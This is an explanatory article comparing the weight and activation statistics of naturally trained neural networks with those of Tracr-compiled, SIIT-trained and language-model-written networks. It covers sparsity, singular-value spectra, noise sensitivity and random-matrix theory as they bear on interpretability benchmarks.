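# Weight and activation statistics that distinguish trained networks from hand-built or compiled ones

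## What are compiled, hand-written and trained networks, and why compare their statistics?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output are its activations. A large language model has billions of weights, and an automatic procedure sets them, so the people who build the model do not know in advance what algorithm it will use. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares this to growing a tomato plant, since a gardener can plant, water and weed without learning how the plant works.

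Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, what algorithm the network uses. Its typical result is a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components together with an account of what each one does. Some methods search for circuits automatically by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measuring how much worse the output gets. Circuits are hard to check in a natural model, one trained only to do its task with no constraint on how it does it, because the correct circuit is unknown. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that any procedure for checking circuits must itself be tested on networks with known circuits, and that the models researchers care about cannot be used for this.

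Several different explanations can fit the same trained network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate circuits. Many different sub-networks reproduced XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations of which logic gates its neurons implemented. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them, using interchange interventions. They ran the network on one input while giving some neurons the values they take on another, and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

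Interpretability methods can return an explanation even when there is no algorithm to find. An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment with some success. The correlations would probably vanish under a proper correction for multiple comparisons. The classifier worked because random processing still passes on information about the words.

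A random network is a useful control because it contains no learned mechanism. The opposite control is a network with a planted circuit, a computation its makers built in, so they know the right explanation.

### Four ways to obtain a network

Ordinary training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, a loss function scores its errors, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This repeats thousands or millions of times. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks this way to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The training data contained only sums and their answers, with no instructions for adding.

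A compiler turns an algorithm into a network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, into the weights of a working model. One of these programs computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x, so the sequence x, a, c, x gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The process uses no examples and no gradient descent, and its makers know which component carries out which line of the program.

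Someone can also write the weights directly. People have long done this for toy networks, and in November 2026 Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do it for small game-playing networks. This can closely resemble compilation. For the game Breakout, according to Maier (2026) in *Weight-Space Programming*, Astra first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then turned the program into weights. In *Spec2Weights*, by Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), a language model wrote a network that maps a date to its day of the week. The model set one constant to 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by one day. With that constant corrected, the network was right for every date from 1600 to 2399.

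Gradient descent can also train a network to implement a chosen circuit. A language model should complete "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the name that occurs only once. Gupta and colleagues specified a three-step circuit for such sentences: find where the repeated name first occurred, fetch the name from that position, then raise the score of every other name. They trained a six-layer transformer with extra penalties that applied when an interchange intervention on one of these steps failed to change the output as the circuit predicts, or when an intervention anywhere else changed the output. They call this method Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) and used it to make the networks in InterpBench, their collection of models with planted circuits.

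Some networks have mixed origins. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, training one projection matrix and freezing all other weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights constrained to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Although gradient descent produced these models and no circuit was planted in them, they do not count as natural.

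### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (characters, words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back. For example, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a small trained model that predicts text one character at a time. The model has a residual stream of 384 numbers per position and four blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

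Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several attention heads, six in this model, that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from the position being scored. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the head adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, each scaled by its proportion.

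The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2,$$

where $x$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices (rectangular tables of weights) and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that comes out of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron. The character model has 1,536 neurons per block, and each has 384 incoming weights in $W_1$ and 384 outgoing weights in $W_2$. Either matrix therefore holds 589,824 weights.

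Most transformers apply layer normalisation before each attention layer and each MLP. This subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Doubling every number in the residual stream therefore makes almost no difference to the layer that reads it. The models that Tracr compiles have no layer normalisation, so the same doubling would change their computation. So the size of the residual stream means something different in the two kinds of model, even when the measurements agree.

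### Histograms, singular values and signatures

The simplest statistic of a weight matrix is a histogram, which counts how many weights fall in each range of values but ignores their positions in the matrix. Singular values depend on those positions too. A matrix maps the unit sphere of input vectors to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The matrix amplifies directions with large singular values and erases those with a singular value of zero. The squares of the singular values make up the matrix's weight spectrum.

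Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, treat trained weights as a kind of data because the weights reflect both the architecture and the course of the optimisation. A training signature is a measurable property of weights or activations that ordinary training tends to produce. Four of them matter here. Weight spectra can have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. Massive activations are a few values hundreds to thousands of times larger than is typical in their layer. Norms, which measure the overall size of a vector or matrix, grow during training. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

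A realism check is any test meant to show that a planted-circuit model resembles a natural one. An artefact is a property that a model has because of how it was made and that a natural model would lack. Tracr's models have many artefacts. For example, most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and each variable of the source program has its own part of the residual stream. A model can have both a training signature and an artefact, so passing a check on one statistic doesn't show that the model is realistic on others.

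### Similar numbers, similar computation

Two questions are easy to run together. Do the numbers in a planted-circuit model look like those in a natural one? And does the model compute in the same way as a natural one? Three tiny matrices are enough to separate them:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

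The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ each contain two ones and two zeros, so their histograms are identical. Applied to a pair of numbers, $A$ returns the pair unchanged, $B$ swaps the two numbers, and $C$ adds them and puts a zero in the second place. Singular values distinguish $C$, which has $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, from $A$ and $B$, which both have 1 and 1, but they don't distinguish $A$ from $B$. Matrices of any size can likewise have the same singular values and do different things. Placing any chosen singular values on a diagonal and multiplying by a random rotation on each side gives a matrix with that spectrum, but it would almost certainly do nothing useful inside a network.

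Two networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the histograms of both weight matrices and, in general, their singular values. Han and colleagues collect symmetries of this kind. The best studied is reordering the neurons within a layer, which leaves the function, the histograms and the singular values unchanged.

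Trained networks show how hard the question about computation can be. In both designs that Zhong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59, the vectors standing for the 59 numbers usually arranged themselves in circles, like the hours on a clock face. Someone who looked only at those vectors would group the two designs together. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they add differently. Networks with ordinary, learned attention multiply entries of the two input vectors, which has the effect of adding their angles. They called this algorithm the Clock. Networks whose attention spreads evenly over the inputs take the average of the two vectors and work out which slice of the circle it falls in, an algorithm they called the Pizza. The two predict different output scores. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, the scores are

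$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Under the Pizza formula the score of the right answer shrinks when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides. After the researchers had isolated a single circle in a network with even attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

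Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. Zhong and colleagues had compared output scores and gradients. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues instead grouped all the neurons that serve one learned representation, compared the shapes of these representations across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm. Answering whether two networks compute in the same way therefore requires a stated test, even for one-layer networks that add small numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

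Planted circuits avoid part of this difficulty, since their makers can intervene on the network to check that it follows the circuit they chose. Neither this check nor a matching histogram shows which algorithm ordinary training would have found for the same task.

### What could go wrong

Methods that researchers develop or tune on planted-circuit models may not work on natural ones. For example, a rule that keeps every component with non-zero weights and discards the rest would do very well on a Tracr model. On a natural model, where hardly any weight is exactly zero, it would keep the whole network. A threshold or penalty strength tuned on compiled models could depend on the same zeros without anyone noticing. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason for building InterpBench. In their view, nobody can tune the built-in preferences of a circuit method on networks as unrealistic as Tracr's.

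The InterpBench models from Gupta and colleagues need the same scrutiny, because other researchers now build on them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a test for language model agents with 84 circuits and 163 annotated components, all from InterpBench, and describes the InterpBench models' weights and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers. For the weights, Gupta and colleagues support this with a histogram of one matrix in models trained on one task. A model could match that histogram and still differ from naturally trained models in its singular values, largest activations or neuron behaviour, and a method tuned on such models could come to rely on any of those differences.

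## What do compiled and hand-written weights look like?

Every weight in a compiled network is there for a known reason, so most of the network's statistics follow from how the compiler builds it. Tracr's method is simple enough to follow by hand on a small program.

### From a RASP program to a transformer

RASP programs operate on whole sequences, starting from `tokens`, the input symbols, and `indices`, their positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the indices are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Lindner and colleagues' main example is `frac_prevs`, a three-line program that computes the fraction of x symbols so far.

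The first is `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, which gives 1 where the symbol is x and 0 elsewhere, here 1, 0, 0, 1. Each value depends only on the symbol at its own position, so an MLP can compute it.

The second is `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`. This builds a selector, a table of ones and zeros in which each row belongs to one position and marks the positions it may draw on. Here every position may draw on itself and on everything before it:

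$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third is `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`, which averages `is_x` over the positions that `prevs` selects. The third row of `prevs` selects x, a and c, whose `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the result is 1/3. An attention head does both the selecting and the averaging.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` at one end and the output at the other.
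2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the maximum length are finite.
3. It turns each operation into a separate MLP or attention head, using a library of blocks that the researchers designed by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones whose results it needs.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network.
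6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The residual stream can represent a variable in two ways. A categorical variable has one dimension for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension that contains its value. The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the symbol, the position, a start-of-sequence marker, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

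The model has two attention layers and two MLPs, although the program needs only one of each. Tracr's architecture always begins with attention, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP puts a 1 in the `is_x` dimension wherever the symbol is x. The second attention layer writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into the `frac_prevs` dimension, and the last MLP also does nothing.

The second attention layer has to turn a table of ones and zeros into an average. An attention head's scores depend on the product of its query and key weights, a matrix called $W_{QK}$. For residual stream vectors $q$ at the current position and $k$ at another, the score is $q^{\top}W_{QK}k$. Tracr sets

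$$W_{QK}=100\,(S+B),$$

where $S$ has a 1 for every pair of positions that the selector allows and $B$ has a single entry of 1/2, which gives the start marker a score of its own. At the position of c, the symbols x, a and c each score 100, the start marker scores 50 and the last x scores 0. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The start marker's share is then smaller than that of a selected symbol by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$, so x, a and c get 1/3 each for all practical purposes. If a selector picks nothing, the start marker's 50 beats the zeros everywhere else and takes all the attention. Tracr needs this default because the outputs of a softmax always add up to 1.

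A second matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. In this program it only needs to map the `is_x` dimension to the `frac_prevs` dimension.

MLPs with numerical inputs approximate functions with steps. Lindner and colleagues' sorting program, for instance, has to count how many positions a selector picks. An attention head can supply $x = 1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the count, and the next MLP must recover $w = 1/x - 1$. A ReLU layer cannot divide, but the compiler knows every value that $x$ can take. If the count is at most 3, those values are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Two ReLU neurons make a step at a threshold $t$:

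$$s_t(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(100(x-t)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(100(x-t)-1\big).$$

The function $s_t(x)$ is 0 up to $t$ and 1 from $t+0.01$ onwards. With thresholds halfway between neighbouring inputs, $3-s_{7/24}(x)-s_{5/12}(x)-s_{3/4}(x)$ gives the required outputs 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four inputs in increasing order. The first weight matrix sorts the input into buckets, and the second maps each bucket to its output.

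### Statistics of a compiled network

Most of the weights are zero. $W_{OV}$ is a 14 × 14 matrix whose only non-zero entry connects `is_x` to `frac_prevs`, so it has one non-zero singular value. For the four positions in the example, $W_{QK}$ contains ten entries of 100 and one of 50, and its non-zero singular values are about 288, 100, 65, 53 and 50. A spectrum like this has a few separate non-zero values that reflect the program's logic.

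The activations are mostly zero too. After the input step, the residual stream at each symbol contains three non-zero numbers: one for the symbol, one for the position and the constant. By the end, at most five of its 14 numbers are non-zero. None is larger than 1, so there are no massive activations.

Because the variables have separate axes, you can read one by looking at the right dimension. The model does not use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. It wastes space by keeping the position dimensions until the last layer, even though nothing uses them after the second attention layer.

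Lindner and colleagues suggest that rotating the axes of the residual stream would make the models harder to read. A random rotation would spread every variable over all 14 dimensions and fill in most of the zeros in the matrices that connect to the stream, so a histogram of the weights could look much more like that of a trained network. The singular values of $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ would not change, and the variables would remain orthogonal.

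### Compressing the residual stream

A learned compression changes the model more than a rotation does. Lindner and colleagues placed a matrix $W$ with 14 rows and $d$ columns between the layers of the finished model and a smaller residual stream. Layers write through $W$ and read through its transpose, so a layer that used to read the vector $x$ now reads $xWW^{\top}$. The model would be unchanged if $WW^{\top}$ were the identity matrix, but that is impossible when $d$ is below 14, so some variables have to overlap or disappear. Lindner and colleagues trained $W$ by gradient descent for 300,000 steps with every other weight frozen. The loss penalised wrong outputs and any difference between each layer's output and that of the original model.

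The model performed essentially as well with six dimensions as with the original 14, but worse with fewer than six. With eight dimensions, the three variables that the task depends on (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for x) mostly had dimensions to themselves, though `is_x` and the input dimension for x shared some space because they carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for the symbols a, b and c had vanished. The position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because a symbol has only one position. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did worse at keeping the variables the task needs.

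Compression produces superposition, but it can also change the algorithm. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the model encoded each number's target position. The compiler had used one dimension per position, but the compressed model appeared to store the target position as a single number. The compiled program's labels therefore no longer exactly described the model, which removes part of the reason for compiling it.

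Gupta and colleagues object that compression leaves the model's structure alone, and that components which are completely zero stay zero. This follows from the algebra. The first attention layer in the `frac_prevs` model writes a vector of zeros, which is still zero after multiplication by $W$. The head that does the averaging now acts on the smaller stream through $W^{\top}W_{OV}W$. The entries of this matrix can all be non-zero, but because $W_{OV}$ has rank one, the product still has only one non-zero singular value. Compression therefore makes the residual stream activations more natural but leaves the computation inside the heads and MLPs as sparse as before.

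### Weights written by language models

Tracr needs a program in a special language, but a language model can write weights from a plain description or ordinary source code, which Takehi and colleagues at MIT call weight-space programming. In their work, GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout in one reply, without tools to run code or test the result. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

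Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, began repeating the experiment a day after the MIT post appeared. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The team also asked Astra for networks that play two altered versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on the altered versions, so Astra was working from the game's code rather than recalling a known network. The comparison with PPO is less certain, because Goworek and colleagues think the MIT baseline was badly tuned. They point to a result of about 679 for tuned PPO, though it may use different scoring.

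Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original Breakout network are non-zero, and only six of its 32 first-layer neurons are used. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The bricks have no effect on the output. Weights of up to 1,000 feed the second layer, so its neurons are either fully off or fully on, much like the steps in a Tracr MLP.

Astra chose the game's strategy itself, but that doesn't show whether it would write the same kind of weights for games it had never seen. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested nine language models on 20 unpublished puzzle games. The models received each game's source code but not its solver or the levels used for scoring. In one condition they filled in the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters. In another they designed their own network in a small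 language of tensor operations. The rules forbade training, fitting and searching over weights. With feedback, the four strongest models' own designs solved 68 to 90% of episodes on unseen levels, and their fixed-architecture networks solved 33 to 56%.

The third large set of written networks comes from *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent is given a Python file that defines a small transformer, and it fills in an empty function that sets the weights. It then revises the code based on its score for 30 to 50 rounds, and the transformer is never trained. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, every run on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on examples the agent had not seen.

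The network for greatest common divisors is a good example of what the agent writes. It repeatedly replaces a pair $(A,B)$ with $(|A-B|,\min(A,B))$, which keeps the greatest common divisor the same. Starting from 48 and 18 the pairs run (30, 18), (12, 18), (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and then (6, 0), where they stop changing. One block of three ReLU neurons does the work, 1,000 times over. Three are enough for positive numbers, because

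$$|A-B|=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A),\qquad \min(A,B)=\mathrm{ReLU}(A)-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B),$$

and all the weights in these formulas are 1, −1 or 0.

Lehmann counted the weights of the game networks and of 21 transformers that Mehta and colleagues' agents wrote for language tasks. Goworek and colleagues did the same for three smaller game networks.

| Networks | Counted by | Weights that are exactly zero | The remaining weights |
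|---|---|---|---|
| 451 game networks, architecture designed by the writer | Lehmann | 93% | 90% are small integers or powers of two |
| Game networks in the fixed architecture | Lehmann | 97% | 86% are small integers or powers of two |
| 21 transformers for language tasks | Lehmann | 99% | 95% are small integers or powers of two |
| Breakout network by GPT-6 Astra | Goworek and colleagues | 96% | median size 10, largest 1,000 |
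| Breakout network by Claude Opus 5.5 | Goworek and colleagues | 94% | median size 30, largest 108 |
| Game network trained with PPO | Goworek and colleagues | almost none | median size 0.08, largest below 9 |

The written networks look like Tracr's. Lehmann calls them programs in network form, with building blocks such as NOT, computed as $1-\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),1)$, and AND, computed as the product of two values. He notes that the rules made this outcome more likely, because a model that isn't allowed to fit or search for weights has to construct them by reasoning. The 99% figure also needs some care because it pools more than 252 million parameters. The language-task networks that Opus wrote had only about 190,000 each, so a few much larger networks probably supply most of the count.

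The ratio of the largest weight to the median does not reliably separate written networks from trained ones. Among non-zero weights, the ratio is 100 for Astra's Breakout network, about 4 for Opus's, and at most about 110 for the trained PPO network. A test that used only this ratio would group Astra's network with the PPO network, even though 96% of the weights in Astra's network are zero and hardly any in the PPO network are.

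Lehmann found that the layout of the weights also differs within one architecture. The fixed network's first layer receives 16 separate colour channels. In the written networks, 73% of the first-layer channels that use colour treat many colours alike: some share a single pattern across at least eight colours, and others hold copies of the same detector for at least four. Every channel in the trained networks uses all 16 colours, with a different pattern for each. The difference matters when the games' appearance changes. With new graphics, Astra's written networks lost 1 percentage point on familiar levels, while networks that had learned by imitating an exact planner fell from 92% to 13%. The writers knew from the source code that colours would vary, whereas the trained networks had seen only a few versions of each game.

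Written networks are not always sparse. Most of the 15 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined are sparse, including one that checks completed Sudoku grids and uses 2,674 of its 177,878 weights. But their network for the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers, has 21,360 non-zero weights out of 31,298, and a decoder for an error-correcting code has 176 out of 196. A rule that identified written networks by their zeros would miss both. The task probably explains the density, since a checksum depends on every digit and a neuron that tests the total needs a connection from nearly every input.

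### Sensitivity to small changes

Small whole-number weights are useful because a network can compute with them without rounding. The standard 32-bit format for weights exactly represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, so nothing is rounded if no intermediate sum passes that limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to prove that many written networks are right on every possible input. The proof fails if the hardware uses a less precise format. Lehmann found that 11 of 60 written game networks changed some of their decisions when a common faster mode of multiplication replaced exact 32-bit arithmetic.

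Lehmann then added random noise to every weight, including the zeros, in 18 fixed-architecture networks, and scaled the noise to the typical size of the weights in each tensor (array of weights). Without noise, the networks solved 51% of episodes on unseen levels. Noise of one ten-millionth of the typical size reduced this to 31%, and noise of one ten-thousandth reduced it to 5%. The smaller amount is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit format, about $6\times10^{-8}$ of a number's size.

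The zeros explain much of the damage at the smallest noise level. When Lehmann added noise only to the non-zero weights, success fell to just 0.45. At a noise level of one ten-thousandth it fell to 0.08, almost as low as the 0.05 with noise on every weight, so the non-zero weights are fragile too. Lehmann attributes the brittleness to large gains and exact cancellations. Repetition may add to the brittleness, since the fixed network runs one block 128 times per move. An error that grew by 10% on each pass would end up about 200,000 times larger.

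Networks that the language models designed themselves held up better on average. Their success fell from 0.95 to 0.72 and then 0.44 at the same two noise levels. Five of the 18 networks lost more than half their success at the smallest noise level, while five others kept theirs at noise levels up to one ten-thousandth.

Further training destroys the fixed-architecture networks for the same reason. By its first checkpoint, PPO had changed the weights by about one ten-thousandth of their overall size, and success had fallen to 0.04. A random change of the same size reduced it to 0.06. So the drop has little to do with what PPO was learning, because almost any change of that size would have caused it. A network trained by gradient descent must have kept working through many such changes.

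Written networks can be made less fragile. Lehmann repeated the task, also requiring the network to keep playing well under noise of one thousandth of the typical weight size, and warned in the prompt that exact zeros, exact cancellations and very large gains usually fail under such noise. Astra's networks solved 0.60 of the episodes without noise, 0.59 with noise of one ten-thousandth and 0.53 with noise of one thousandth. Its ordinary networks for the same games solved 0.63, 0.05 and 0.05. GPT-6.1 Sol also succeeded, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Sensitivity to noise therefore depends partly on whether the prompt asks for robustness, so a noise test would not reliably identify a written network. PPO still ruined the robust networks. Its first update changed them by about a thousandth of their overall size, far more than it had changed the ordinary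 ones.

### Can training find these weights?

Lindner and colleagues describe Tracr's models as weight settings that a network could in principle learn. Lehmann's experiments suggest that training often fails to learn written networks in practice. Astra had designed a network for each of the 20 games. Lehmann kept the designs, replaced the weights with ordinary random starting values, and trained each network for up to six hours to imitate either an exact planner or a language model's Python program for the game. The trained networks solved 1% of episodes on unseen levels, while the networks with Astra's weights solved 89%. The trained networks did no better on the starting positions they had trained on.

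In nine of the 20 designs, at least 99% of the weights received no gradient at the start. An early operation that limits a value to a fixed range had the same output for every input, so changing the weights before it did not affect the loss. Other runs diverged. The same training methods worked in the fixed architecture, where networks fitted 90 to 96% of their training positions. A longer search or a better starting point might still succeed with Astra's designs. Even so, these networks show that an architecture can contain a working circuit that ordinary training would almost never reach.

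Tracr's networks and most of the game networks implement a short program, but there is no such program for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for this task under the same conditions, with no access to the images. They used MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of the digits 0 to 9. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two layers of 32 neurons. Astra made the first layer detect ink in particular regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second layer compare the results with several imagined versions of each digit.

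The three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images correctly, an average of 49.6%. Guessing would give about 10%. A network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images reached 96.7%, and a method that only compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%. The written networks did well on 0s and 1s, at 74 to 86%, and badly on 9s, at 17 to 23%. Astra did just as well when asked for a network for digits turned on their side, so it was using rough knowledge of what digits look like rather than recalling a known solution.

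Language tasks are similar. Mehta and colleagues' best sentiment classifier has one neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns, and an attention layer that detects earlier words such as "not" and reverses the positive evidence that follows them. It performed fairly well, but the agent's paraphrase-recognition networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to write networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. When the models could choose the design, all three wrote facts as sentences and stored each one as a row in a sparse table. In one of Claude Opus 5.5's networks, the table had 4,288 facts and 3,368 concepts, with about seven non-zero entries per fact, or 0.2% of the table. Removing one written line changed about one answer on the 3,530-question test.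 The best network of this kind scored 54.4%, compared with 25% for guessing and 82.1% for a small pretrained language model after fine-tuning.

Ok and Lee also had Opus write the weights of an ordinary two-layer transformer, and accuracy averaged 36.1%. In another test, they let Opus design the network but forbade rows of facts. Its networks then had between 84 million and 392 million non-zero values instead of about half a million, and accuracy fell by about five points, to 45.6%.

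## Why do trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra?

Ordinary training starts from random weights, so the spectrum of a random matrix is the baseline for a trained one. For a large random matrix, that spectrum is almost completely predictable, even though the individual entries are not.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

The weight spectrum of an $N \times M$ matrix $W$ with $M < N$ consists of its squared singular values, which are the $M$ eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$. All eigenvalues below are divided by $N$ so that matrices of different sizes can be compared. Their average is then the mean squared entry of $W$.

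Suppose the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. As the matrix grows with the ratio $q=M/N$ fixed, the histogram of eigenvalues settles on the Marchenko–Pastur law. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, give the density as

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi q\sigma^2\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2(1\pm\sqrt{q})^2,$$

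between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero outside them. The entries need not follow a bell curve, as long as their fourth moment is finite.

The eigenvalues spread out because some directions fit the random entries by chance. A direction chosen in advance gets a value close to $\sigma^2$, the average of many random squares. But a matrix with many columns has many directions, and the best of them gets a value well above $\sigma^2$. When there are few columns for each row, the edges of the spectrum are close to $\sigma^2$. For a square matrix, they are at 0 and $4\sigma^2$.

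The MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 model are 768 by 3,072, so $q=0.25$ and $\sqrt{q}=0.5$. The edges are therefore at $0.5^2=0.25$ and $1.5^2=2.25$ times the variance. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, the eigenvalues run from 0.0001 to 0.0009. The character model described earlier has the same $q$ and so the same edges.

The upper edge is slightly blurred in a matrix of finite size. The largest eigenvalue of a random 768 by 3,072 matrix varies by about $0.01\sigma^2$, according to a formula used in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018). A value of $2.4\sigma^2$ would therefore be very strong evidence that the entries are not independent.

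### Outliers and the tail

Martin and Mahoney model a trained matrix as a random matrix plus a learned part, $W\approx W_{\text{rand}}+\Delta$. In the simplest case $\Delta$ has rank one, which means that it detects one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. Let $|\Delta|$ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in units where the random entries have variance 1. An eigenvalue then leaves the random bulk only if $|\Delta|>(NM)^{1/4}$, and it lands at

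$$\lambda_{\max}=\left(q+\frac{|\Delta|^2}{N}\right)\left(1+\frac{N}{|\Delta|^2}\right).$$

For the 768 by 3,072 matrix, the threshold is 39.2. A pattern twice that strong produces an eigenvalue of $(0.25+2)(1+0.5)=3.375$, well beyond the edge at 2.25. If the pattern is spread evenly over the 2.36 million entries, it changes each one by only 0.05 standard deviations, so it is visible in the spectrum but not in a histogram of the weights.

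Several strong patterns give several outliers. Patterns of many different strengths fill the space between the bulk and the outliers until the edge disappears. Martin and Mahoney arranged these possibilities into what they called "5+1" phases:

1. Random-like: the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the whole spectrum.
2. Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues sit just past the edge.
3. Bulk plus spikes: some eigenvalues lie far outside a bulk that still looks random.
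4. Bulk-decay: the edge itself blurs into a tail.
5. Heavy-tailed: no choice of variance gives a good Marchenko–Pastur fit.
6. Rank collapse, the "+1": many eigenvalues are close to zero, which they produced by penalising large weights very strongly.

The image classifiers LeNet5 and AlexNet show the difference between the third and fifth phases. In LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, most eigenvalues of the first fully connected layer formed a bulk that ended near 3.5, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, with a few outliers between about 5 and 25. In AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, the eigenvalues of the corresponding layer ran up to about 30 with no visible edge. Attempts to fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to AlexNet's next layer failed.

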